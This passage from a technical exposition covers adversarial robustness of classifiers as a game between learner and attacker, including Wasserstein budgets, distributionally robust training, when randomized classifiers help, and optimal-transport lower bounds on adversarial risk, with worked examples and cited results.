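In the example, this is the minimum of 0.2λ + max(1 − λ, 0), which is 0.2, at λ = 1. At this λ the attacker is indifferent between moving an example and leaving it, so λ alone would allow any error rate from 0 to 1. The budget fixes the rate at 0.2.

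When the distances differ, an attacker with an average budget should start with the examples closest to the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that the attacker's problem is a fractional knapsack problem, the task of filling a bag with the most valuable goods when one may take part of an item. Suppose there are ten equally likely examples, one at distance 0.5 from the boundary and nine at distance 1, and the budget is 0.2. Moving the nearest example uses 0.05, and the remaining 0.15 is enough to move one and a half of the others, so the error rate is 25%. To reach that rate, the attacker has to split an example, moving half of its probability and leaving the rest, so randomization can help under an average budget even against a fixed learner.

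The learner's incentives also differ between a per-example budget and an average budget. Consider two classifiers that make no mistakes on clean data, one with every example at distance 0.3 from the boundary and the other with every example at distance 3. Both have zero adversarial risk under a per-example budget of 0.2, but under an average budget of 0.2 the risk is 2/3 for the first and 1/15 for the second. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a small enough average budget, the best classifier makes the fewest errors on clean data and, among classifiers with that few errors, has the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified example.

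The per-example and average budgets are the two ends of a family of constraints, ∫ dᵖ dπ ≤ εᵖ for p ≥ 1. Setting p = 1 gives the average budget, and as p grows, long moves use up more of the budget. In the example with every distance equal to 1, the error rate is 0.2ᵖ, which is 4% for p = 2 and tends to the per-example result of zero as p goes to infinity.

The choice of constraint matters a great deal on real networks. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked the same image classifiers under three of these constraints. The table gives the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached on one network per dataset, with ε = 8/255 of the pixel range for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

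| Dataset | Clean | Per-example budget | p = 2 | Average budget (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Part of the drop comes from how the attacker divides its budget. An earlier attack for p = 2, which moves the full probability of each image to a single altered version, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.71%. Le and colleagues added candidates closer to the boundary and used a linear program to distribute the probability among them, which reduced the accuracy to 31.42%. They also note that an optimal attack on N examples needs at most N + 1 altered ones, so it never has to split the probability of more than one example.

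The lower figures do not mean that the per-example results were wrong. Any attack that respects a per-example budget also respects an average budget of the same size, so the attacker with the average budget is always at least as strong. With an average budget of 8/255, for example, it could leave nine images out of ten alone and change every pixel of the tenth by 80/255, almost a third of the full range. A change that large makes it doubtful that the label is still correct. Meunier and colleagues object to the average budget because it does not match the usual attack, in which no point may move by more than ε.

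### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust optimization fits a model to the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of the data. If transport cost defines the neighbourhood, the method is called Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization, and it amounts to adversarial training with a perturbation budget shared across examples. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) developed a version for neural networks. They considered a fixed budget intractable for deep networks, so they replaced it with a penalty on transport cost, weighted by λ. Starting from a clean example z₀, their training loop uses gradient ascent on z to increase ℓ(θ, z) − λc(z₀, z). The penalty discourages z from moving far from z₀, so the loop doesn't need the projection step of standard adversarial training.

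Gradient ascent reliably finds the worst z if the objective has a single peak. Let c be half the squared distance, and let L be the greatest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as z moves. The loss can curve upwards at most at rate L, while the penalty curves downwards at rate λ. If λ is greater than L, the objective curves downwards everywhere, so it has only one peak. For example, the loss z²/2 on a line has L = 1. For λ > 1, the worst altered example is λz₀/(λ − 1), which is 2z₀ for λ = 2 and 1.1z₀ for λ = 11. For λ < 1, there is no worst example, because the attacker gains without limit by moving farther away.

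When λ is above L, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent does. The duality formula also gives them a certificate that, for any λ and any average budget ρ on c, the worst loss is at most λρ plus the average penalized loss. The certificate requires the true maximum of the penalized loss, which is why the condition on λ matters. That condition excludes ReLU networks, because their activation function has a kink and no finite L exists. For these networks, finding the worst altered example is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations and promise guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness.

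*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the condition defeats the purpose of adversarial training. L is hard to bound for a deep network. Known upper bounds on a simpler quantity, how fast the output of a network like AlexNet can change, already reach the order of a million. A λ large enough to ensure the condition holds keeps the altered examples so close to the clean ones that adversarial risk is almost the same as ordinary risk. If λ is small enough to allow serious attacks, the attacker's objective has many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a poor one.

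They propose using a connection between the data points. The attacker's problem splits into one per example, but these problems differ only in the starting point z₀, which restricts which solutions can occur together. Suppose an attack moves an example at 0 to 3 and another of the same class at 1 to 2. The squared distances add up to 9 + 1 = 10. If the two examples exchange destinations, the altered data and the learner's loss stay the same, but the squared distances add up to 4 + 4 = 8. The first attack therefore cannot be optimal. In an optimal attack, no exchange or larger permutation of destinations can reduce the total squared distance, a property called cyclical monotonicity.

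In one dimension, running gradient ascent separately from each example produces a cyclically monotone attack if the steps are small enough. In two or more dimensions this can fail, and the attacker then moves examples farther than it needs to for the same gain. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues offer two remedies. The first alternates gradient ascent with reassigning the altered examples to the clean ones. The second represents the whole attack as the gradient of a convex neural network, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity. Both did better than standard adversarial training in their experiments, and the second gave the best overall robustness on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters. Cyclical monotonicity is necessary for an optimal attack but not sufficient, since an attack that leaves every example unchanged also has it.

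Another difficulty is that training restricts the attacker to a sample instead of P. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Wasserstein training, like standard adversarial training, suffers from robust overfitting, where further training after a certain point makes the model less robust on test data. Their remedy lets the attacker move the examples and then also shift the resulting distribution by up to γ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This second shift represents the difference between the sample and P. In their experiments, the remedy reduced the overfitting considerably.

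They prove that with enough data, the worst loss in this larger set very probably exceeds the model's loss under P. The amount of data required grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the space of examples. Liu and colleagues argue that real images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But a 26-dimensional cube contains 10²⁶ cubes a tenth as wide, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

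Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study attackers that can move examples up to a distance δ without penalty and face a gradually rising penalty beyond it. In the example with every distance equal to 1, if the first 0.2 is free and the rest is penalized at λ per unit, the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.8λ to reach the boundary and attacks when λ is below 1.25. For bounded losses and suitable models, Birrell and Shen prove that the value of the game on a sample approaches its value on P as the sample grows. They also cover attackers that may change the frequencies of the examples, with a penalty, before moving them. The given data restrict such attackers only partly. Birrell and Shen report that both the gradual penalty and the reweighting improved robustness in earlier experiments,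 the reweighting because it concentrates training on the most difficult examples.

### When the attacker cannot choose a single point

For a free attacker, the worst distribution causes the same loss as the worst point. This holds only if the attacker can put all its probability on that point. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, study repeated games in which the adversary may use only certain distributions in each round. They point out that if the allowed distributions do not include point masses, a supremum over distributions can no longer be written as a supremum over points.

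Suppose the learner errs only on an interval of width 0.01. An attacker that can choose a single point can cause a loss of 1. If the attacker has to spread its probability evenly over an interval of width 0.1, at most a tenth of that probability can fall where the learner errs, so it can cause a loss of at most 0.1.

Pinning is a restriction of this kind. The attacked distribution can be a point mass only if the attacker can move all the data to one point. In the example with a common and a rare input, the classifier that errs on the rare one has a loss of 1 at its worst point, but the pinned attacker can cause an expected loss of at most 0.001. Under a per-example budget or a penalty for moving data, the worst point and the worst distribution still give equal losses for each clean example separately, because the attacker can send all of that example's probability to one destination. An average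 budget can break this equality too, as it did when the attacker had to split an example's probability between destinations.

The gap can determine whether a problem is learnable. Rakhlin and colleagues consider a learner who must predict in each round whether a number between 0 and 1 lies below an unknown threshold. An adversary with unlimited precision can always pick a number in the middle of the range where the threshold might still be, then declare that the answer the learner was less likely to give is correct. The learner is wrong at least half the time on average, even though some threshold is consistent with every declared answer so far.

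Now suppose that random noise, uniform over an interval of width γ, shifts each number before the learner is tested on it. The adversary can no longer hit ever smaller ranges. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that over T rounds, some strategy keeps the learner's expected number of errors within

2 + √(2T(4 log T + log(1/γ)))

of the number that the best fixed threshold would make. For a million rounds and γ equal to one millionth, this is about 11,800 errors, or 1.2% of the rounds. Since γ enters only through its logarithm, even exponentially small noise is enough.

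Changing the payoff restores the equality. An attacker whose moves are subject to noise chooses the centre of a distribution, and its payoff at each centre is the learner's loss averaged over the noise. It may choose any distribution over centres, including a point mass, so the worst distribution is again no worse than the worst single centre. In the interval example, the worst centre causes an average loss of 0.1.

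## When an equilibrium exists and when randomising helps

In the three-point game, both players did better by tossing a coin than by committing to a pure strategy, but the learner had only two classifiers. When it has more, published theorems seem to conflict on whether randomising helps it. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that their game has no pure equilibrium and that a random mixture of classifiers can beat any single one, whereas Pydi and Jog prove that their game does have a pure equilibrium. Both games have two classes and a pinned attacker with a per-example budget, but they penalise attacks differently.

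### When attacks have a price

Pinot and colleagues use the 0-1 loss. A classifier in their game is the sign of a continuous function, and a point where the function is zero counts as an error for either class. Examples of both classes can occur anywhere in the input space, and the budget ε is below 1.

If the budget is the attacker's only limit, a pure equilibrium can exist. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line with standard deviation 1, the negatives with mean −1 and the positives with mean 1. The best classifier on clean data answers "positive" to the right of 0 and has an error rate of 15.9%. Now suppose the budget ε is 0.5, and the attacker moves every negative 0.5 to the right and every positive 0.5 to the left. The means become −0.5 and 0.5, so the best boundary is still at 0, and the error rate rises to 30.9%. The attacker can't raise it further, because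 every example that started within 0.5 of the boundary is already misclassified.

Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as trivial because the attacker moves examples that are too far away to cross the boundary and examples that the classifier already gets wrong. But the equilibrium depends on these moves. Positives that start between 0.5 and 1 end up between 0 and 0.5, which gives the learner a reason to keep answering "positive" there.

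To discourage such moves, Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff. It is λ times either the share of examples that the attacker moves or the average distance that it moves them, with λ between 0 and 1. Under the penalty on the share, the attacker's best response treats each example as follows:

- If the classifier already gets the example wrong, the attacker has a payoff of 1 without moving it, so it leaves it alone.
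- If the classifier is right and the boundary is out of reach, a move would cost λ and achieve nothing, so the attacker again leaves it alone.
- If the classifier is right and the boundary is within reach, the attacker moves the example across and gets 1 − λ instead of 0.

Under the distance penalty, the attacker chooses the same examples but moves each only to the nearest point on the boundary. The payoff is then 1 − λd, where d is the distance moved, and it is positive because λ and ε are both below 1.

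In the example with normal distributions, the attacker now moves only the positives between 0 and 0.5 and the negatives between −0.5 and 0. This leaves only negatives between 0 and 0.5, so the learner should answer "negative" there and, by symmetry, "positive" between −0.5 and 0. The new classifier gets the positives that started between 0 and 0.5 wrong if they stay where they are, so the attacker should stop moving them and avoid the penalty for doing so.

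The same thing happens with any classifier that uses both labels. The optimal attack moves one class out of a strip beside the boundary but leaves the other class there, so the learner should change its answer in the strip. The classifier is therefore not a best response to the best attack on it and cannot be part of a pure equilibrium. This argument doesn't apply to a constant classifier, which has no boundary. If negatives are the more probable class at every input, a learner that always answers "negative" and an attacker that moves nothing form a pure equilibrium under either penalty.

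Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot produce a perfect defence, since a different attack becomes optimal after each round. They also conclude that an attack designed to work on every classifier is always less effective than one tailored to a given classifier. Strictly, the second conclusion also requires each player to have an optimal first move, since a game can lack an equilibrium simply because such a move does not exist.

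### Why a lottery helps against a price

Let h₁ be the classifier with its boundary at 0, and let h₂ have its boundary at 0.5, so that it answers "negative" in the strip that the attacker cleared of positives. (The learner's full best response would also change the strip to the left of 0, but the proof by Pinot and colleagues changes only one side.) Suppose the penalty is on the share of examples moved, with λ = 1/2, and the learner uses h₁ with probability 3/4 and h₂ with probability 1/4. The table gives the most the attacker can get from each kind of example near the strip.

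| Example | Against h₁ | Against the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Positive between 0 and 0.5 | 1/2, by crossing 0 | 1/2, by crossing 0 |
| Positive between 0.5 and 1 | 0, by staying | 0, by staying |
| Negative between 0 and 0.5 | 1, by staying | 3/4, by staying |
| Negative between −0.5 and 0 | 1/2, by crossing 0 | 1/4, by crossing 0 |

The attacker gets 1/4 less from every negative within 0.5 of the old boundary, and no more from any other example. Its total payoff falls from 23.4% to 20.3%, and the error rate under attack falls from 30.9% to 27.8%.

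The lottery works because the attacker incurs the full penalty for a move that succeeds only some of the time. For instance, moving a positive from 0.7 to 0.3 would fool h₂ but not h₁, so the attacker would gain 1/4 and incur a penalty of 1/2. Pinot and colleagues prove that the lottery beats h₁ whenever it picks h₁ with a probability below 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ. They prove a similar result for the penalty on distance. A pair of networks they trained on this principle was also more robust on CIFAR-10 than a single adversarially trained network.

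Without the penalty, this lottery is worse than h₁ alone, with an error rate of 31.4% compared with 30.9%. The attacker is no longer penalised for moving points, so it can move positives into the strip, where they have a 1/4 chance of being misclassified. It can also move negatives from the strip to the right of 0.5, where both classifiers get them wrong.

### Lotteries close the duality gap

Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players randomize. For an attacker with a per-example budget and no penalty, Meunier and colleagues settled most of the question with their Theorem 1. It assumes that the loss is bounded and, for each θ, upper semicontinuous in the example. The learner may choose any lottery over any set of models, and there may be any number of classes. Then

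inf over ν, max over Q of ∫∫ ℓ(θ, z) dν(θ) dQ(z) = max over Q, inf over ν of ∫∫ ℓ(θ, z) dν(θ) dQ(z),

where Q ranges over the attack set A_ε(P). In other words, the duality gap is zero.

The proof uses a minimax theorem of Ky Fan's. Fan's theorem requires the maximizing player's set to be convex and compact. The payoff must be concave and upper semicontinuous in that player's choice and convex in the other's. Meunier and colleagues check these conditions in turn:

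1. The attack set is convex and compact, by their Proposition 1.
2. The payoff is linear in each measure, so it is concave in Q and convex in ν.
3. For a fixed ν, the average loss U(z) is upper semicontinuous in z, because averaging bounded losses over θ preserves that property. The expectation of U is then upper semicontinuous in Q, because U is the limit of a decreasing sequence of continuous functions, and the expectations of continuous functions converge.

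Fan's theorem requires no continuity on the learner's side. Sion's theorem requires the payoff to be lower semicontinuous in ν, and the 0-1 loss generally fails that condition because it jumps up when the decision boundary reaches an example.

The attacker always has an optimal Q. The learner may have no optimal lottery, but it can get arbitrarily close to the value of the game, so approximate equilibria always exist. An optimal lottery exists if the number of models is finite, because the adversarial risk is then a continuous function of their probabilities. One also exists if Θ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ.

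Under the 0-1 loss, the learner may have no optimum even when Θ is compact. Suppose every example is positive, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the budget is 0.1, and the models have the score θ(x − θ) for θ between 0 and 1. For θ > 0, the model predicts "positive" to the right of θ, so its adversarial risk is θ + 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. This risk falls towards 0.1 as θ approaches 0, but at θ = 0 the score is zero everywhere, every example counts as an error, and the risk is 1. So no model or lottery over models achieves a risk of 0.1.

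Fan's theorem also applies to the game with a penalty if the attacker chooses a coupling. Both penalties are linear in the coupling and cannot jump up at a limit, so the attacker's payoff is still concave and upper semicontinuous. The game that Pinot and colleagues studied therefore has approximate mixed equilibria but generally no pure ones.

The learner does not always need a lottery. Meunier and colleagues show that the gap is zero for single models if Θ is convex and the loss is convex in θ. The learner can then replace a lottery with the single model whose parameters are the lottery's average, because by convexity this model's loss is no higher on any example. Neural networks do not meet this condition. The learner also needs no lottery when the classes lie more than 2ε apart, because the classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class then has zero adversarial risk.

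### The choice of classifiers

In the three-point game, f₁ and f₂ each have an adversarial risk of 1 and an even lottery over them has 3/4, but always answering "negative" has only 1/2. No classifier or lottery can do better, because the attacker can move all the positives from −1 and 1 to 0, where the negatives are, and any answer there is wrong for half of the examples. Once the learner may use the constant classifier, the game has a pure equilibrium with value 1/2, and the lottery over f₁ and f₂ no longer helps.

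With two classes and no price on attacks, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given lottery. Let p(x) be the probability that the lottery answers "positive" at x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, let h_t be the deterministic classifier that answers "positive" wherever p(x) is greater than t. Suppose the attacker can move a negative example to a point where p is 0.7, and to none where it is higher. The lottery's worst loss on that example is 0.7. The classifier h_t can be fooled on it only if t is below 0.7, which is true of 70% of the thresholds. The same reasoning works for positive examples, with the lowest p in place of the highest. Writing R for adversarial risk, we get

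R(ν) = ∫₀¹ R(h_t) dt.

The lottery's risk is the average of the risks of the classifiers h_t, so at least one h_t has a risk no higher than the lottery's.

For the even lottery over f₁ and f₂, p is 1/2 to the left of −1/2 and to the right of 1/2, and 0 in between. If t is below 1/2, h_t answers "positive" in both outer regions. It makes no mistakes on clean data, but the attacker can fool it on every example, so its risk is 1. If t is at least 1/2, h_t always answers "negative" and its risk is 1/2. The two risks average 3/4, which is also the lottery's risk.

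With two classes, a randomized classifier can therefore beat every classifier the learner is allowed to use only if the learner is not allowed to use the better h_t. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the conflicting findings about randomized classifiers by starting from a base set of deterministic ones. For lotteries over several models, and for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs or parameters, the paper explicitly describes a set of deterministic classifiers that contains a replacement. When the lottery is over finitely many models, h_t is a weighted vote with threshold t.

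Pydi and Jog allow the learner every measurable classifier, which means any region for the answer "positive" whose probability is well defined. For inputs in ordinary d-dimensional space, they prove that the duality gap is zero and that both players have optimal pure strategies: a region for the learner, and one altered distribution per class for the attacker. The proof rests on an inequality for any two regions A and B,

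R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) ≤ R(A) + R(B).

By the formula for R(ν), the left side is twice the risk of an even lottery over A and B. The lottery's risk is therefore no higher than the average risk of A and B, but at least one of their union and intersection has a risk no higher than the lottery's. Pydi and Jog also prove that the gap is zero in more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, though they do not show that an optimal region exists there.

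These results are consistent with those of Pinot and colleagues, because the formula for R(ν) does not hold when attacks are penalised. A move against a single h_t either fools the classifier completely or does nothing, but a move against a lottery may raise the probability of an error by less than λ, in which case the attacker does not make it. The attacker's payoff can therefore be lower against the lottery than against every h_t. In the example with normal distributions, the only classifiers h_t are h₁ and h₂, and the attacker's payoff is lower against the lottery than against either of them.

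If the learner has only two classifiers and the attacker faces no penalty, there is a simple test for whether a lottery helps. Some examples have altered versions that fool each classifier separately but none that fools both. Let a be their total probability. The adversarial risk of an even lottery is the average of the two classifiers' adversarial risks, minus a/2. An even lottery therefore beats the better classifier exactly when a is greater than the difference between their risks, and if it does not, no uneven lottery does either. In the three-point game, the risks are equal and a is 1/2, because all the negatives are examples of this kind, so an even lottery helps. For h₁ and h₂, a is zero, which is why their lottery failed without the penalty. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions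 for lotteries over several models to be useful and base a boosting algorithm on their analysis.

Meunier and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional version of the three-point game, with a normal cloud of negatives at the origin and clouds of positives 3 units away on either side. The learner had ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The best randomised mixture of them had a lower adversarial risk than the best single one only when the adversary's budget exceeded 2. Even then, the threshold argument implies that some single nonlinear classifier would have done at least as well as the mixture.

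### More than two classes

With three classes, no single number p(x) describes a lottery's answers, so the threshold argument breaks down. Suppose three equally likely examples, each of a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle whose sides are all 1.9, and the budget is 1. The adversary can move any two examples to a common point, but not all three, because the centre of the triangle is about 1.1 from each corner. A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at that common point, so it is wrong for at least one of the two examples. It can therefore be safe on at most one of the three, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3.

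A lottery can do better. Take two classifiers that are both right wherever only one example can reach, and give them these answers elsewhere:

| Examples that can meet there | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker can fool either classifier on every example, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. No altered example fools both, so an even lottery between them has a risk of 1/2. No learner can do better, because the attacker can fix one meeting point in each region and move each example to the point in one of its two regions with equal probability, which makes every answer wrong at least half the time. Without lotteries, the learner's lowest risk is 2/3 even if it may use any classifier, so the duality gap is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The pure equilibrium that Pydi and Jog found for two classes therefore need not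 exist with three.

The difference is clear in a graph where each example is a node and two nodes are joined if the examples belong to different classes and can meet. A deterministic classifier can be safe on a set of examples only if no two of them are joined. A lottery can be partly safe. If it is right on example i with probability at least sᵢ under any attack, then sᵢ + sⱼ ≤ 1 whenever i and j are joined. With two classes, every line joins a positive to a negative, and by a standard theorem about such graphs, partial safety never achieves a higher total than the best choice of 0 or 1 for each sᵢ. In the triangle, setting every sᵢ to 1/2 gives a total of 3/2, while the best choice of 0s and 1s gives only 1.

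Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, also use graph theory to study randomization with many classes on discrete data. They point out that most earlier theory covered only two classes and gave limited insight into the harder multiclass case.

### Simultaneous play and leader-follower play

In an equilibrium, neither player knows the other's choice in advance. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one player commits first and the other responds. Pinot and colleagues credit Brückner and Scheffer with modelling attacks and defences this way in 2011. The learner leads in adversarial training, because the attacker responds to the current model. The attacker leads when it must prepare altered examples without knowing which model will receive them.

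Only the leader can benefit from randomising, because neither the attacker nor the learner gains by randomising against a fixed opponent. Against a fixed attack, the loss of a lottery over models is the average of the models' losses, so at least one of those models does at least as well as the lottery.

When both players may randomize, the game has the same value whether the learner moves first, the attacker moves first, or they move simultaneously (Theorem 1). A lottery that minimizes adversarial risk is optimal for the learner in all three versions. But an attack that is a best response to that lottery may be a poor choice for an attacker that moves first. In the three-point game, pushing all the negatives to the left is a best response to the even lottery over f₁ and f₂, but if the attacker committed to that push first, the learner would use f₂ and lose 1/2 instead of 3/4.

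The theorem also implies that an attack prepared in advance can be as strong as a tailored one. If the learner has an optimal lottery, the attacker's optimal Q causes as much loss against it as any attack designed with knowledge of the lottery. Pinot and colleagues argued that an attack prepared in advance must be weaker, but they were considering a learner with a single classifier.

Randomising also makes the attacker's problem harder when the learner moves first. Meunier and colleagues show that finding the best attack is NP-hard even when the learner chooses among linear classifiers with equal probability. Suppose a positive example is at the origin and every decision boundary passes through it. The attacker has to find a direction that lies on the wrong side of as many boundaries as possible, which is equivalent to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a set of points.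 An attacker that finds only an approximate answer may cause less loss than the theory assumes. But the theory also assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities and not which classifier the learner has drawn. If the attacker sees the draw, the loss in the game with f₁ and f₂ goes back up to 1.

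## The lowest risk any classifier can reach

When the learner can use any measurable classifier, the value of the game depends only on the data distribution P and the attack cost. This value is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every network, regardless of architecture or training. Calculating it means solving an optimal transport problem, which is to find the lowest total cost of moving one distribution onto another.

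### Pairing the two classes

Under a per-example budget ε, the attacker can move a positive and a negative example to the same point exactly when they are at most 2ε apart. As with the cats and dogs at positions 0 and 1, no classifier is safe on both examples in such a pair.

Now let the classes be equally likely, with input distributions p₀ and p₁, and take a coupling of p₀ and p₁. This coupling pairs examples of one class with examples of the other, not clean examples with altered ones. Let D be the smallest share of pairs that must be more than 2ε apart:

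D = min over couplings π of p₀ and p₁ of π{(x₀, x₁): d(x₀, x₁) > 2ε}.

In the best coupling, a share 1 − D of the pairs can meet, and every classifier fails on at least one member of each of them. Its error rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least 1 − D. Each class makes up half of the data, so the adversarial risk is at least half of that. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that some classifier reaches this bound, so

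lowest adversarial risk = ½(1 − D).

For finitely many examples, this is essentially König's theorem about graphs whose lines all run between two groups of nodes. The theorem states that the largest number of lines that share no node equals the smallest number of nodes that touch every line. If we draw a line between each positive and negative example that can meet, that smallest set of nodes is the set of examples the best classifier gets wrong under attack. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, also derived the lowest risk from a transport cost between the classes, and worked out the best couplings for normal, uniform and triangular distributions in one dimension.

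Take ε = 1, and let all negatives be at 0, with 60% of the positives at 1 and 40% at 5. The negatives can meet the positives at 1 but not those at 5, so at best 40% of the pairs are too far apart. This gives D = 0.4 and a lowest adversarial risk of 0.3. A classifier that answers "positive" only to the right of 3 reaches it:

| Classifier | Error rate on clean data | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
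| "Positive" to the right of 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Positive" to the right of 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always "negative" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first classifier protects the negatives from the attacker by misclassifying the positives at 1. The second makes no mistakes on clean data, but the attacker can fool it on everything except the positives at 5. Any other classifier that is right on all the clean data has the same weakness, because the attacker can move the points at 0 to 1 and the points at 1 to 0.

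The attacker can also guarantee 0.3 if it commits first, by moving the positives from 1 to 0. The two attacked class distributions then differ only in the 40% of positives at 5. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set, is 0.4. Pydi and Jog prove that D is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can achieve between the two classes, provided any two points have a midpoint. So the attacker does best by making the classes as hard to tell apart as its budget allows.

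They also extended the formula to classes of unequal probability. If class 0 is T times as common as class 1, with T ≥ 1, then

lowest adversarial risk = (1/(T + 1)) · [1 − min over q ≤ Tp₀ of D(q, p₁)],

where q is a probability distribution that selects which part of the more common class to pair with the rarer one. The lowest risk is thus the largest amount of probability that one can pair across the classes within 2ε. If negatives make up 80% of the data in the example, the positives at 1 have a total probability of 0.12, and the lowest risk is 0.12. If positives make up 80%, there is 0.48 at 1 but only 0.2 of negatives to pair with it, so the lowest risk is 0.2, and a classifier that always answers "positive" reaches it.

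### Normal distributions and images

Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem exactly for two equally likely normal classes with the same covariance and opposite means. The best attack shifts each class a fixed amount towards the other, as in the earlier example with means of −1 and 1, and a linear classifier is the best response to it.

With many features, the bound also shows how much accuracy a classifier loses by being robust. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the others within a class. One strong feature has class means of ±1, and a hundred weak ones have class means of ±0.2. If the attacker can change every feature by 0.2, it can move the weak features' class means to 0 and the strong feature's to ±0.8.

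| Linear classifier | Error rate on clean data | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data, uses all features | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The lowest risk any classifier can reach is 21.2%. The best robust classifier ignores the weak features, as in the equilibrium of the game Balcan and colleagues studied.

For a sample of images, the calculation has three steps:

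1. Take k images from each class and calculate the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
2. Mark the pairs that are at most 2ε apart.
3. Find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice.

If this set has m pairs, the lowest adversarial risk on the 2k images is m/(2k). Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound for 2,000 images each from classes 3 and 7 of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They measured the attacker's budget in Euclidean distance and compared the bound with the loss of adversarially trained networks. The networks' loss was higher than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training no longer converged beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the bound reached the level of random guessing at a much larger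 budget than on the other two datasets, so training failed there well before the sample made robustness impossible.

Under the more common limit on the change to each pixel, the images of the two classes were too far apart for the bound to be of much interest, so it does little to explain why the best robust networks still misclassify a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

### Groups of classes

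With more than two classes, considering pairs is not enough, because the attacker can move examples from three or more classes to the same point. In the following results, the learner can assign each class a probability at every input, which covers both single classifiers and probability distributions over classifiers.

Let Pᵢ be the part of P with label i, so that its total is the probability of class i, and let Qᵢ be its attacked version. Against a fixed attack, the learner should choose the class with the most probability at each input. Now lay a measure M over all the Qᵢ, so that M is at least as large as each of them everywhere. The smallest such M equals the largest Qᵢ at every input, so its total M(X) over the input space X is the learner's best accuracy. The attacker wants to stack the classes on top of each other so that a small M covers them all. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022),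 in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, show that the value of the game is

1 − min over M, Q₁, …, Q_K of { M(X) + Σᵢ C(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) : Qᵢ ≤ M for every i },

where C is the transport cost. They call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions, chosen to make the total cost of moving them all onto it as small as possible. In the generalised version, each class only has to fit under M and need not fill it.

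The learner's side of the same problem is a packing problem. Let gᵢ(x) be the probability with which the learner is sure to be right on an example x of class i, whatever the attacker does. Under a per-example budget, the value is one minus the maximum of

Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ dPᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in A} gᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ 1

for every group A of classes and every choice of one example from each class in A that the attacker can bring to a common point. The constraint holds because the learner's probabilities for the different classes add up to 1 at that point.

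In the earlier three-class triangle, with sides of 1.9 and a budget of 1, the best packing sets every gᵢ to 1/2, which again gives a value of 1/2. The attacker achieves the same value using an M with probability 1/6 at each of three meeting points. If the sides shrink to 1.7, the centre is within distance 1 of all three corners, so the three gᵢ can sum to at most 1 and the value rises to 2/3.

The number of constraints grows very fast. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose one image from every class. In practice, researchers consider only groups of two or three classes. Dropping constraints can only help the learner, so the result is still a valid lower bound, but it may be lower than the true minimum risk. In the smaller triangle, pairs alone give 1/2 instead of 2/3. If the largest group has m classes, the bound cannot exceed 1 −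 1/m, because the learner can set every gᵢ to 1/m.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

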